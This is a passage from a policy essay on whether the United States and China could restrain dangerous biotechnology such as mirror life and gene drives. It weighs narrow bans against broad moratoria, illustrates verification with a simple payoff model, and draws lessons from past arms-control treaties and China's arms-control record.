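Glickstein and colleagues estimate ten to 30 years, as the 38 scientists did in 2024. WHO says at least a decade. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, considers the goal "well beyond the reach of present-day science". His group needed nearly four years to make one fragment of a mirror protein, the longest such chain anyone had reported. He points out that researchers do not yet know how to assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts.

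The estimates depend on how hard anyone tries. The two scientists writing in Think Global Health know of nobody who still aims to create mirror life. Cuéllar and colleagues say a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might create it sooner. By comparison, China's national programme put $330 million into all of synthetic biology from 2018 to 2022, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology* (2023). Few universities or terrorist groups could raise $500 million, but the American and Chinese governments, which have the most to lose, are for now among the few organisations that could, and so could make the danger arrive sooner.

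### Talks between American and Chinese experts

American and Chinese biosecurity experts have been meeting for more than a decade. The Johns Hopkins center and Tianjin University began working together in 2012, with support from the US State Department and China's foreign ministry, according to the South China Morning Post's *Amid tensions over Covid-19 origins, China and the world need to cooperate more on biosafety*. Participants at one meeting suggested an international gathering like the 1975 Asilomar conference, where geneticists agreed to restrict their own experiments with recombinant DNA.

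In China, such work has sometimes become official policy. Tianjin University drafted a code of conduct for biologists with support from two Chinese ministries. It developed into the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which scientists from more than 20 countries worked on. By September 2021, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was promoting the guidelines in its *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021). Expert proposals on mirror life could follow the same route, although a ban would constrain a government much more than a code of conduct does.

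The joint statement of February 2026 came out of a Track II meeting in Beijing the previous November. It was signed by the two chairs of the talks, Jaime Yassif, then vice president for biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), and Dai Huaicheng, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). Neither government signed it. NTI lists the participants as experts from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations, and its account mentions no approval from officials on either side.

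It is unclear how closely CACDA reflects Beijing's views. A Chinese arms control association would probably not publish a text that its government strongly opposed, but the government could tolerate it without intending to act on it.

Two of the seven points in the statement would lead to new rules. NTI and CACDA want manufacturers of synthetic DNA and RNA to be required to screen both orders and customers, and they want national and international frameworks to guard against mirror life. Each country would require screening under its own laws, so that proposal is a form of parallel restraint. Screening could also help with verification.

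The other points are proposals for cooperation rather than limits. They cover preventing misuse by non-state actors, jointly assessing new risks, investing in safeguards for AI tools used in biology, developing expert standards for overseeing dual-use research, and training younger specialists.

### Why the statement dwells on terrorists

The statement does not mention either country's state programmes. This is a serious gap, since arms control is usually meant to reassure each government about what the other is doing. NTI and CACDA do not explain the omission, but the likely reason is that a text about state programmes might have ended the talks. The United States has publicly questioned whether China complies with the BWC, and two private organisations could neither investigate nor settle that accusation.

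The clause on mirror life is broader than the rest. If mirror organisms should "never be created", the rule covers military laboratories as well as terrorists. In practice, it would apply mainly to governments and well-funded laboratories, because only they could make the first mirror organism.

Their restraint would also help to keep mirror life away from terrorists, who are much less likely to obtain a mirror bacterium if the best laboratories never learn how to make one. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warns that continued progress could make the work cheaper and simpler, so more people might attempt it.

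Enhanced viruses are a harder problem because many laboratories can already work with dangerous viruses, and each government might suspect the other's army of doing so. An agreement about terrorists would not reduce that suspicion.

### From expert agreement to government policy

The Carnegie Endowment is trying to turn the scientific warning into detailed policy. Its Mirror Life Policy Working Group plans to publish recommendations on where to set limits and how governments and international bodies could act on them. Six members work at institutions in mainland China. They include Zhang Weiwen, George Gao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Li Fujian of China Foreign Affairs University and Shen Dingli of the Grandview Institution. The American members include Relman and Rose Gottemoeller of Stanford. All members serve as individuals, so their agreement would not commit either country.

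Beijing does not appear to have published any rule or statement on mirror life. The closest general rule may be the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, which China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued jointly with several other ministries and academies. They require an ethics review for research on listed topics. An English-language summary of the list mentions the genetic engineering of human germ cells and invasive brain-computer interfaces, but not mirror organisms. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who helped brief governments about the danger, told Ornes that his colleagues had spoken to the Chinese government only "indirectly".

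The United States has gone further by denying federal money to the creation of mirror organisms. The two countries' scientists therefore agree more closely than their governments' published policies do. If Beijing announced a matching funding rule, both countries would be restraining this work without having negotiated anything. Beijing would give up little, since no Chinese scientist is known to be trying to make a mirror organism. Chinese officials might be silent because they object to some part of the idea, but they may simply not have given a hypothetical organism much attention.

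### Where the line would fall

Nearly everyone in this debate would allow research on single mirror molecules, and almost nobody defends creating a living mirror organism. They disagree about the steps in between, especially the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that builds proteins. Adamala would draw the line there, because she thinks the path from a mirror ribosome to a living organism would be fairly straightforward. WHO reports that some other scientists also treat it as a red line.

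Zhu has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. He expects it to speed up drug discovery by producing large numbers of mirror peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. These molecules last longer in the body and tend to provoke a milder immune response. Dozens of mirror molecules are already under development as possible treatments for cancer, infections and other diseases. Zhu says his ribosome could make only short peptides and small proteins, whereas a living cell needs hundreds to thousands of different components.

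Zhu accepts that nobody should create organisms that endanger people or the environment, but he thinks broad limits on research are premature. He proposes that governments wait until a checkpoint, when somebody has assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror version would be much harder to build, so he believes governments would still have time to regulate it and would know more about what they were regulating.

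Others also want to wait. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a pharmaceutical company, as saying that "we should not restrict research too early". A 2026 summary of a workshop at the US National Academies includes a point from individual speakers that it is premature to identify measures to reduce the risk.

A checkpoint would appeal to rival governments because they could respond to a public achievement instead of arguing about a forecast. But the BWC entered into force more than five years after Nixon renounced biological weapons, even though the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a treaty. Zhu's plan works only if the time between building an ordinary cell and building a mirror one is longer than that. It would also fail if somebody reached the checkpoint in secret or found a route to mirror life that bypassed it.

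Ireland reports that Fady would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them for manufacturing outside cells if nobody ever put one into an organism or a synthetic cell. This compromise would keep most of the medical benefit but, like a limit on virology, would require outsiders to trust the laboratory's intentions.

The scientists on both sides have something at stake. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some researchers may want to protect their own lines of work, and Zhu is building the mirror ribosome that others want to forbid. Adamala gave up a grant-funded project, which suggests that she is sincere but does not make her right about ribosomes. She says that pursuing mirror life is not worth the risk, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life*. WHO partly supports her, saying that better chemical methods could supply enough mirror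 molecules for medicine. If so, the ribosome would be convenient but not necessary, and banning it would do less harm than Zhu fears. Neither side can yet show how much a mirror ribosome would speed up drug discovery.

What a ban covers also affects relations between the two countries. A ban on mirror organisms would end no known project in either country, but a ban on mirror ribosomes would end a prominent Chinese one. If the United States proposed a ribosome ban, Chinese officials might suspect that the Americans wanted to hold back a competitor. Chinese scientists such as Zhang could make the proposal more credible in Beijing than American officials could.

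Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, prefers clear, narrow red lines to sweeping frameworks that try to anticipate every danger, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Negotiators could follow this advice by banning the organism now and leaving the ribosome for later. Both governments could probably accept that ban, but it would let laboratories come within a few steps of making the organism. That would be tolerable if the only worry were a rival government, since neither side would gain by taking the last steps. The ban would protect less well against a reckless scientist or an extremist, who could finish the work after others had done most of it.

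Ireland reports that RAND has considered using the Biological Weapons Convention to ban mirror cells. The convention already forbids biological agents that have no peaceful justification. If its members formally agreed that mirror organisms could never have such a justification, they could treat the existing text as a complete ban on them. This approach would not work for mirror ribosomes, which have a plausible medical use.

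### Giving up something that nobody wants

Even a successful ban on mirror life might be weak evidence that rivals could agree to limit anything they value. If no army or company wants mirror bacteria, the ban would show only that they can give up something they have no use for.

Some people did want mirror life. Glass told Ornes that "everybody" at the 2019 meeting thought the idea was "cool". He later feared that much of his work over 20 years could be preparing the way for a catastrophe. Adamala and Glass write in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they rarely call for bans and normally defend scientists' freedom. They and their colleagues gave up a scientific ambition, and funders withdrew support they had recently offered. This is evidence that scientists can restrain themselves before an accident happens, but not that governments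 will give up a military or commercial advantage, because no government thought it had one in mirror life.

No one can be sure that governments will remain uninterested. South Africa, like the Soviet Union, once pursued biological weapons in secret. The two scientists writing in Think Global Health find it hard to imagine who would want such an indiscriminate weapon, apart from extremists trying to do as much harm as possible, but Esvelt thinks somebody could turn mirror life into a weapon. RAND has tested existing rules against several scenarios, including one in which political tensions lead to the development of a new biological weapon. A government that expected to lose a war might also see some value in threatening a disaster that would hurt everyone, including itself.

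This is a reason to agree early. Both countries give up little by accepting a ban while no army has a programme to defend and no company has invested in a product. A ban would be harder to negotiate after a government had spent $1 billion. If mirror life proves impossible or harmless, the two countries will have lost very little by banning it, and under the scientists' proposal they could lift the ban if compelling evidence of safety emerged.

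Negotiations over mirror life could be useful in themselves. American and Chinese officials would have to agree on a scientific assessment, write a definition and decide whom to call about a suspicious experiment. They could practise on a subject where neither side had much to hide. They might then find it easier to discuss enhanced viruses, although the two countries' interests would still conflict.

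The other activities that worry people meet the conditions for a narrow ban less well. Pathogen enhancement and gene drives have uses that governments would be reluctant to give up, and heritable editing does not endanger a rival's population. If governments agree only to limits that require almost no sacrifice, most of this work will continue.

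## The view that a wide pause is needed and possible

Some people see this as the main fault of narrow bans. They would rather halt a whole field, or a large part of it, until safeguards are ready. No government has proposed such a pause between the United States and China. Proposals for broad pauses come mostly from environmental and Indigenous peoples' groups, which address them to all governments and worry more about ecosystems than about weapons.

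### The declaration of 2012

According to Sharp's *International Coalition Unveils Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology* (2012), 111 organisations signed a declaration on synthetic biology in March 2012. The declaration, *The Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology*, by Friends of the Earth, the International Center for Technology Assessment and ETC Group, calls the field "extreme genetic engineering". The signatories wanted a moratorium on the environmental release and commercial use of synthetic organisms. Before lifting it, governments would have to set a research agenda in the public interest, consider alternatives, assess the effects on health, nature and the economy, and build oversight that could keep pace with the technology. Developers would have to prove that their products were safe.

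The moratorium did not cover laboratory research. The signatories also wanted a permanent ban on using synthetic biology to change the human genome or the microbes that live in the body. They were less clear about deliberate releases, calling for a suspension in one passage and an outright ban in another.

Some bioethicists partly agreed. An essay from The Hastings Center described the deliberate release of synthetic microbes as a good candidate for at least a temporary ban. The ecologist Allison Snow had earlier told a US presidential commission the same.

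### Gene drives and the biodiversity convention

Campaigners then focused on gene drives and on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty. China is a party to the treaty but the United States is not, so US officials attend meetings only as observers and their government has no duty to follow the decisions. The convention already had a moratorium on "terminator" seeds, which are engineered to grow into plants with sterile seed so that farmers cannot save and replant it. In 2010 its parties had also urged caution about releasing synthetic life and acknowledged that any country could suspend such releases under its own law.

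The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity never adopted a moratorium on gene drives. Their 2016 decision, *Synthetic biology*, merely notes that an earlier appeal for precaution "can also apply to some living modified organisms containing gene drives". The November 2018 decision was stronger. According to the wording published by ETC Group (2018), one of the organisations behind the 2012 declaration, governments should "only consider" releasing gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, after a case-by-case scientific risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. "Where appropriate", they should also seek or obtain the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

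A government that believes it has met these conditions can go ahead. IP-Watch (2018) reported that groups that had wanted a moratorium still welcomed the decision. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Conflict of interest policy and caution on gene drives* credits Bolivia with holding out for the consent language despite opposition from Canada, Brazil and Colombia, and describes a sudden shift by many African governments in favour of gene drives. The parties decide by consensus, so China accepted both decisions, but that doesn't show how much it cared about them.

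Some governments still support precaution. India, Egypt, Russia and Costa Rica were among those calling for it at talks in August 2026, according to Third World Network, an advocacy organisation. But before those talks, IIFB (2026), the Indigenous peoples' forum at the Convention on Biological Diversity, circulated a draft decision that included an action plan for sharing the technology and helping countries use it. Many developing countries want access to synthetic biology as well as protection from it. The parties adopted a decision on synthetic biology at their conference in Yerevan in October 2026, according to the convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

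### A moratorium that failed by one vote

Campaigners came closer at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, state agencies and more than a thousand non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Its resolutions do not bind governments. In 2004 the members passed *A moratorium on the further release of Genetically Modified Organisms (GMOs)*, which called for a halt to new releases until developers could show "beyond reasonable doubt" that the releases were safe.

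NGOs supported the moratorium much more strongly than governments did. GMWatch's *The full spec on World Conservation Union's call for a GM moratorium* (2004) reports that NGOs voted 219 to 22 in favour and states voted 84 to 48. Each state had three votes, so 28 states were in favour and 16 against. The US State Department stated for the record that it had stayed out of the deliberations and taken no national position. Sweden objected that it already assessed releases case by case. Companies and farmers continued to release modified crops.

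In October 2025 IUCN's members considered Motion 133, which called for a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. POLLINIS, a French group that campaigns for pollinators, proposed it. IUCN (2025) lists seven co-sponsors, none of them a government. More than 90 NGOs supported it, according to Save Our Seeds' *No “Undo Button” for Nature* (2025).

The moratorium's sponsors and their allies faced a competing motion for a policy of judging each use on its merits. *IUCN World Conservation Congress Highlights* (Nyingi, Bertram and colleagues, 2025) reported that Germany asked the members to delay that policy until the moratorium text was ready. The members approved the policy anyway.

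The next day Minderoo, an Australian foundation, argued that a moratorium would contradict the biodiversity convention's 2018 decision, which campaigners had welcomed as a victory. After a long debate the members approved five amendments and then narrowly rejected the amended motion, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* reports that the motion failed by one vote and that the case-by-case policy received 88% support. IUCN's *Vote results* (2025) offers individual voting records only to members, so the public cannot check how the Chinese and American members voted.

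### Whether narrow lines erode

Supporters of a wide pause argue that researchers will gradually undermine a narrow ban by working just short of what it prohibits. A ban on mirror organisms would have this weakness if it allowed mirror ribosomes.

A narrow ban can also cover only the dangers that people have thought of. The 2012 declaration briefly mentions mirror biology, which some scientists had suggested as a way to keep engineered organisms from mixing with natural ones. The signatories replied that nobody understood it well enough to call it safe or should test it outside a laboratory. Scientists did not issue their warning about mirror bacteria until 2024, so a list of red lines written by experts in 2012 would probably have left mirror bacteria out.

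But neither the declaration's moratorium nor Motion 133 would have stopped anyone from making mirror bacteria in a laboratory. Both proposals cover many organisms but apply only when somebody sells a product or releases it outdoors. An enhanced virus is dangerous as soon as it exists, because it might escape. To protect people from laboratory accidents, a pause would have to cover research that campaigners have deliberately exempted.

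### Whether a complete halt is easier to police

A complete halt would be much easier to verify than a limit, because any activity would be a breach and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what a virologist intended.

Suppose a country has 1,000 laboratories that work with engineered viruses, and one is breaking the rules. Inspectors have a 90% chance of catching it, but they also wrongly suspect 5% of the honest laboratories, because lawful and unlawful work look alike. They will raise about 50 false alarms and at most one true one, and the accused government can plausibly explain away any of them. These numbers are invented, but the problem gets worse as lawful work becomes more common. If all 1,000 laboratories had to close, any still operating would be in violation, whatever its staff said they were doing.

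The advantage lasts only as long as the halt has no exceptions, and governments would certainly demand some, starting with vaccines and treatments for patients. The floor text of Motion 133, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), explicitly allowed contained research, including on vaccines, though not the release of vaccines designed to spread by themselves between wild animals. A military laboratory could use an exception like that to cover banned work, and inspectors would again have to judge intentions. Hospitals and factories would also keep using much of the same equipment for other purposes, so its presence would be weak evidence of a violation.

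The argument works better for releases. A government cannot easily claim that a gene drive in wild mosquitoes is contained research. Scientists in a neighbouring country could test mosquitoes they catch themselves for the drive, without needing permission to inspect a laboratory, although they might find it too late to stop it spreading.

### What the pause would cover

Negotiators would need a narrower term than "genetic engineering", which covers putting a human gene into bacteria to make insulin, as well as routine experiments in biology departments everywhere. "Synthetic biology" is also too vague. In 2016 the biodiversity convention acknowledged an expert group's definition that called it "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology", but a regulator could not use that phrase to decide where the older biotechnology stops.

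Technology can also change what a ban covers. The 2012 declaration would have prohibited any use of synthetic biology to alter the human genome. Read literally, it might now rule out the gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease.

Even conservationists who had the text of Motion 133 disagreed about its scope. The Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS) described it as a blanket moratorium that could block gene-edited crops, malaria research and substitutes for the horseshoe crab blood used in medical testing. GTEA (2025), a group of experts connected with IUCN's French committee, insisted that it was not a blanket ban. WCS was probably right about some malaria research, since gene-drive mosquitoes are wild animals that pass on their modifications. Its claim about horseshoe crab blood was weaker, because the floor text concerned releases into nature and a factory can make a substitute in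 closed tanks.

That text would also have renamed the moratorium a "precautionary deferment" and limited it mainly to modified wild organisms that can reproduce and spread. These changes made the proposal easier to accept and much narrower.

One option is to pause only dangerous work, whatever its field. The US policy on gain-of-function research is meant to do this. A US-Chinese version would require both governments to apply the same test of danger in the same way, and to trust each other's judgement about experiments whose results nobody knows yet. It would still be a limit, so it would have the same policing problems as other limits.

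### What the two countries would give up

A wide pause would stop medicines and crops with large markets, which changes the incentives in the payoff model. The model already includes G, the gain from developing alone, and c, the expected harm from each programme. It must now also include B, the benefits a country gets from its own work whatever its rival does, such as cured patients and better harvests.

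Each country now scores B − 2c if both develop and still scores 0 if both hold back, so a pause leaves them better off only when B is less than 2c. The chance of detection needed to make cheating unprofitable also rises, from (G − c)/(G + c) to (G + B − c)/(G + c).

| Benefit of a country's own work (B) | Each country's score if both develop | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 9% |
| 5 | −5 | 55% |
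| 10 | 0 | 100% |

*Illustrative values, with G = 6 and c = 5.*

If no benefits are at stake, inspectors need to catch only one cheat in 11. Once B reaches 10, they would need to catch every cheat, and the agreement would leave neither country better off. Mirror life belongs near the top of the table, and cancer drugs would fall well below its last row.

Widening a pause also raises c, because it prevents more kinds of accident. But most of the danger comes from a few activities, while most of the benefit comes from the rest, so beyond a certain point each addition to the pause sacrifices far more benefit than it adds in safety. Easier policing would have to make up for this loss, which is unlikely because governments would want exceptions.

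A pause has an advantage over a ban here, since it delays benefits instead of abolishing them. A two-year halt would cost a drug company much less than a permanent one, but it could still do great harm to people who fall ill in the meantime. WCS says research on malaria transmission could save hundreds of thousands of lives.

### Whether time would help

GTEA mainly argues that a moratorium would give people time to consider fundamental questions and perhaps develop ways to assess the risks. This argument is most persuasive for organisms that spread by themselves. A government that waits can still release a gene drive later, but it may be unable to recall one it has already released, and neighbouring countries will have to live with the result.

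Whether safeguards need a pause to catch up is less clear. Motion 133 itself refers to WHO guidance on testing modified mosquitoes and to voluntary guidance on gene drives under the Cartagena Protocol, the biodiversity convention's agreement on modified organisms. Experts wrote both without a worldwide pause. A pause might have given them more time, but it could also have made the work less urgent.

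A broad moratorium can even hinder a safeguard. Some scientists have proposed "suicide genes" that would kill an engineered organism if it escaped. The 2012 signatories objected that these genes often fail through mutation and that the convention's moratorium on terminator technology made relying on them legally dubious. The first objection is a good reason for caution, but the legal one would apply even if somebody made the genes reliable.

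Someone must also decide when the pause ends. Seychelles complained in 2004 that nobody was likely to establish the safety of modified organisms "anytime soon", so a moratorium that waited for proof would last indefinitely and sacrifice useful medicines. The moratorium in Motion 133 would have lasted until IUCN's members voted to end it, and they normally meet every four years. The condition for ending the US funding pause on gain-of-function research is easier to meet, since it requires new procedures rather than proof of safety.

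Washington and Beijing would find it harder to agree on when to end the pause. If resuming work required both governments' consent, either could withhold it to hold back a competitor. If each could decide alone, the pause would last only as long as the more impatient government wanted. A fixed end date would avoid both problems, but every laboratory could then prepare to resume work on that date, even if the safeguards weren't ready.

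## What rival powers have agreed to limit, and how those limits ended

Rival powers have agreed before to a fixed-term pause in building the most important weapon of their day, the battleship. In 1921 US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the leading navies stop building battleships for ten years, according to EBSCO's *Washington Disarmament Conference*. They agreed, and in February 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan also promised to keep their battleship fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. All three scrapped ships to reach that ratio, including some still under construction.

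Great powers do sometimes limit technologies that matter to them. The pessimists could still be right that rivals give up only the technologies they can spare, and return to them when they want them again. Nine agreements from roughly the past century help test this narrower claim.

| Agreement | What it limited | Why both sides wanted it | How they checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Cost of a naval race | Attachés and published plans | Japan gave notice in 1934; lapsed in 1936 |
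| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Fallout; the shock of the Cuban missile crisis | Each side's own sensors | Still in force |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Cost and predictability | Satellites | Expired in 1977; both sides largely kept to it until 1986 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Fear that defences would lead to more missiles | Satellites | United States withdrew in 2002 |
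| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Dangerous manoeuvres by ships and aircraft | Fear of an accidental clash | Crews' reports and regular meetings | Still in force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Short warning times in Europe | Inspectors until 2001; satellites | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | Short-range nuclear weapons | Fear of losing control of them as the Soviet Union broke up | No agreed method | No formal end; United States accuses Russia of breaking them |
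| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Limited military value; fear of their spread | Declarations and inspectors | Still in force |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each | Cost and predictability | Data exchanges and inspectors | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

### Limits on ships and missiles

Each government had its own reasons to sign in 1922. An official U.S. Navy history says President Harding hoped to benefit politically from a popular cause, and that the public in Britain, France and Italy had also tired of military spending. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* says Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, accepted a smaller fleet because the Americans would have to shrink theirs too. Three battleships to America's five was probably a better ratio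 than Japan could have achieved in an arms race against a far bigger economy. Japan also won an American promise not to strengthen bases in the Philippines and Guam.

The treaty provided for no inspectors, and they were hardly necessary because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreigners can watch. But it did not limit the number of smaller warships, so the navies competed in cruisers instead until another treaty restricted those in 1930.

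Politics did more than cheating to end the arrangement. After Japan seized Manchuria, the United States warned that it might no longer feel bound by its promise about the Philippines and Guam, because Japan had broken a companion treaty on China. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from a Japanese state archive, traces the collapse of the wider settlement from the seizure of Manchuria. Many Japanese officers had come to resent the ratio, and in December 1934 Tokyo gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. American and British leaders took the failure of the last naval conference in 1936 calmly because they expected to win any naval race, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The historian Stephen Pelz concluded that this failure began the race that culminated at Pearl Harbor.

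The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarine yards, so SALT I (named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) froze the number of launchers. It did not limit warheads, and both countries then fitted missiles with several warheads each, much as the navies had turned to cruisers.

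The ABM Treaty limited missile defences when they barely worked. If one country could shoot down half of its rival's missiles, the rival would want twice as many. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed not to defend their whole territory, and not to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air or in space. The treaty is the closest precedent for restraining a new technology before anyone has perfected it, and it held for 30 years. The United States left in 2002 because it wanted protection against countries with small arsenals, such as North Korea.

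Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory in each country. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile after that, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, said in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that Russian violations had put his country at an "intolerable disadvantage". In 2019, American officials also complained that China had never joined the treaty and could build as many of the banned missiles as it liked.

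New START replaced a 1991 treaty. The United States and Russia had both met its limits by February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation a year after invading Ukraine. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, for the first time in decades no agreement limited the largest nuclear arsenals, as Dawn's *US urges new ‘three-way nuclear deal’ with Russia and China* (2026) reported.

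DiNanno points out that the treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used. President Putin offered to keep to its limits informally while they worked out a new agreement, but President Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). DiNanno argues that the limits had stopped serving American interests because they didn't cover Russia's short-range weapons, its new nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, or any Chinese weapons. But the United States also lost a source of information when the treaty ended. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces* that the treaty's declarations used to supply official figures on deployed forces, and that outsiders must now rely on estimates.

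### Rules that have lasted

The three agreements still in force set no ratio between the parties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped the American, British and Soviet explosions that were spreading radioactive fallout, but all three governments could keep testing underground. They had also tried to ban underground tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Other countries can detect debris from an explosion in the open air without inspectors. France and China refused to sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. The treaty survived because the two largest nuclear powers cared mainly about each other.

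The Incidents at Sea Agreement gave American and Soviet captains safety rules and a way to back down from a confrontation, without requiring either navy to give up ships. In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, Kühn and Williams (2024) would like the United States and China to try more agreements like this, which restrict risky conduct rather than the number of weapons. They concede that Beijing has shown little enthusiasm. Beijing says that preventing crises should come before managing them, which they interpret as a complaint about American warships near China.

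The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most relevant of the three to biology, because ordinary industry uses many of the same chemicals as a weapons programme. Inspectors visit both commercial plants and military sites in China and the United States. By 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. But Syria used chemical weapons on its own people after joining, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. The convention remained in force partly because these violations did not threaten any major power with defeat.

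The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 are the best example of parallel restraint. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar Soviet measures about a week later. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, reinforced those measures in 1992. The two sides could move so fast because they didn't negotiate a text.

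They also did not agree on any way to check compliance. Inspectors could have settled much of the argument 30 years ago over whether Russia kept its promises. DiNanno says the United States destroyed thousands of warheads and missiles, while Russia failed to remove or destroy its own and instead "modernized and expanded" them. This seems too harsh, because Russia probably did give up most of its shorter-range weapons, even if it broke some of its promises. Kristensen and Korda cite the head of US Strategic Command, who put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads in March 2026, with 2,600 of them for long-range forces. That leaves about 2,000 for shorter-range weapons, whereas most estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 exceed 10,000. The State Department itself reported the same month that it saw no sign yet of a large increase.

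### Giving up what is cheap

States mostly sign agreements that require them to give up little, and they leave no treaty behind when they value a weapon too highly to discuss it seriously. A list of successful treaties therefore makes restraint look easier than it is. The same selection problem affects which treaties last. The three agreements still in force are among those that require the least sacrifice, so their survival is weak evidence of whether rivals would give up something they wanted.

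We can judge what a limit achieved partly by what governments did after it ended. If a treaty had only recorded what both sides meant to do anyway, they would have carried on much as before. Japan instead began building the two largest battleships in history in 1937, each far above the old size limit. DiNanno says that American missiles of the kind the INF Treaty banned are now close to deployment. After leaving the ABM Treaty, the United States put 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. It now plans a much larger system called Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

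It is too early to judge New START this way. SIPRI expects both Russia and the United States to deploy more warheads in the coming years, and DiNanno says his government has regained several options, including expanding its current forces.

These cases suggest that the limits held governments back, but the test is imperfect, since states often leave a treaty because they have started to want what it forbids. American interest in medium-range missiles in 2019 owed a lot to China's growing power, so it does not prove that the United States would have built them in 1995.

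What a government gives up by accepting limits also changes with politics. Harding's voters wanted lower spending, and Gorbachev wanted to rescue the Soviet economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* reports that progress on missile treaties depended on the wider US-Soviet relationship and quickened as the Cold War ended. In the payoff model, G (the gain from going ahead alone) depends partly on who is in power and what they want. A weapon that one leader would never give up may look like a waste of money to the next. This weakens the pessimists' case a little, because a government's refusal today need not last. But it also means that negotiators cannot count on an agreement outliving the leaders who made it.

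The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a precedent for banning something that nobody has yet, because its parties promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had done so. DiNanno says Russia is now developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, which would break the treaty only if Russia deployed it. A ban on mirror organisms that did not cover mirror ribosomes would have the same gap, because countries could still develop a precursor to what it banned.

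### China's record

China stayed out of most of the Cold War agreements. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

Kühn and Williams point out that China now takes part in more than a dozen multilateral agreements on weapons but avoids bilateral ones that limit particular types. This preference makes sense for a country with a smaller arsenal. A multilateral treaty such as the Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rule to every member, while a deal with Washington on numbers of weapons might fix China's arsenal in second or third place. Beijing might therefore find a worldwide ban on mirror life easier to accept than a bilateral ban with the same terms.

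China's nuclear arsenal has grown quickly. Erickson (2025) cites a Pentagon estimate that China had warheads in the "low 200s" around 2020 and in the low 600s by 2024. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon found production had slowed but still expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. SIPRI's estimate rose only from about 600 to 620 during 2025. To reach 1,000 by January 2030, China would have to add about 95 warheads a year, which is close to its pace in the early 2020s but almost five times the increase SIPRI estimated for 2025. Even then, it would have only about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia.

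Warheads are only one measure of a nuclear arsenal. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, though it keeps most of its warheads in storage.

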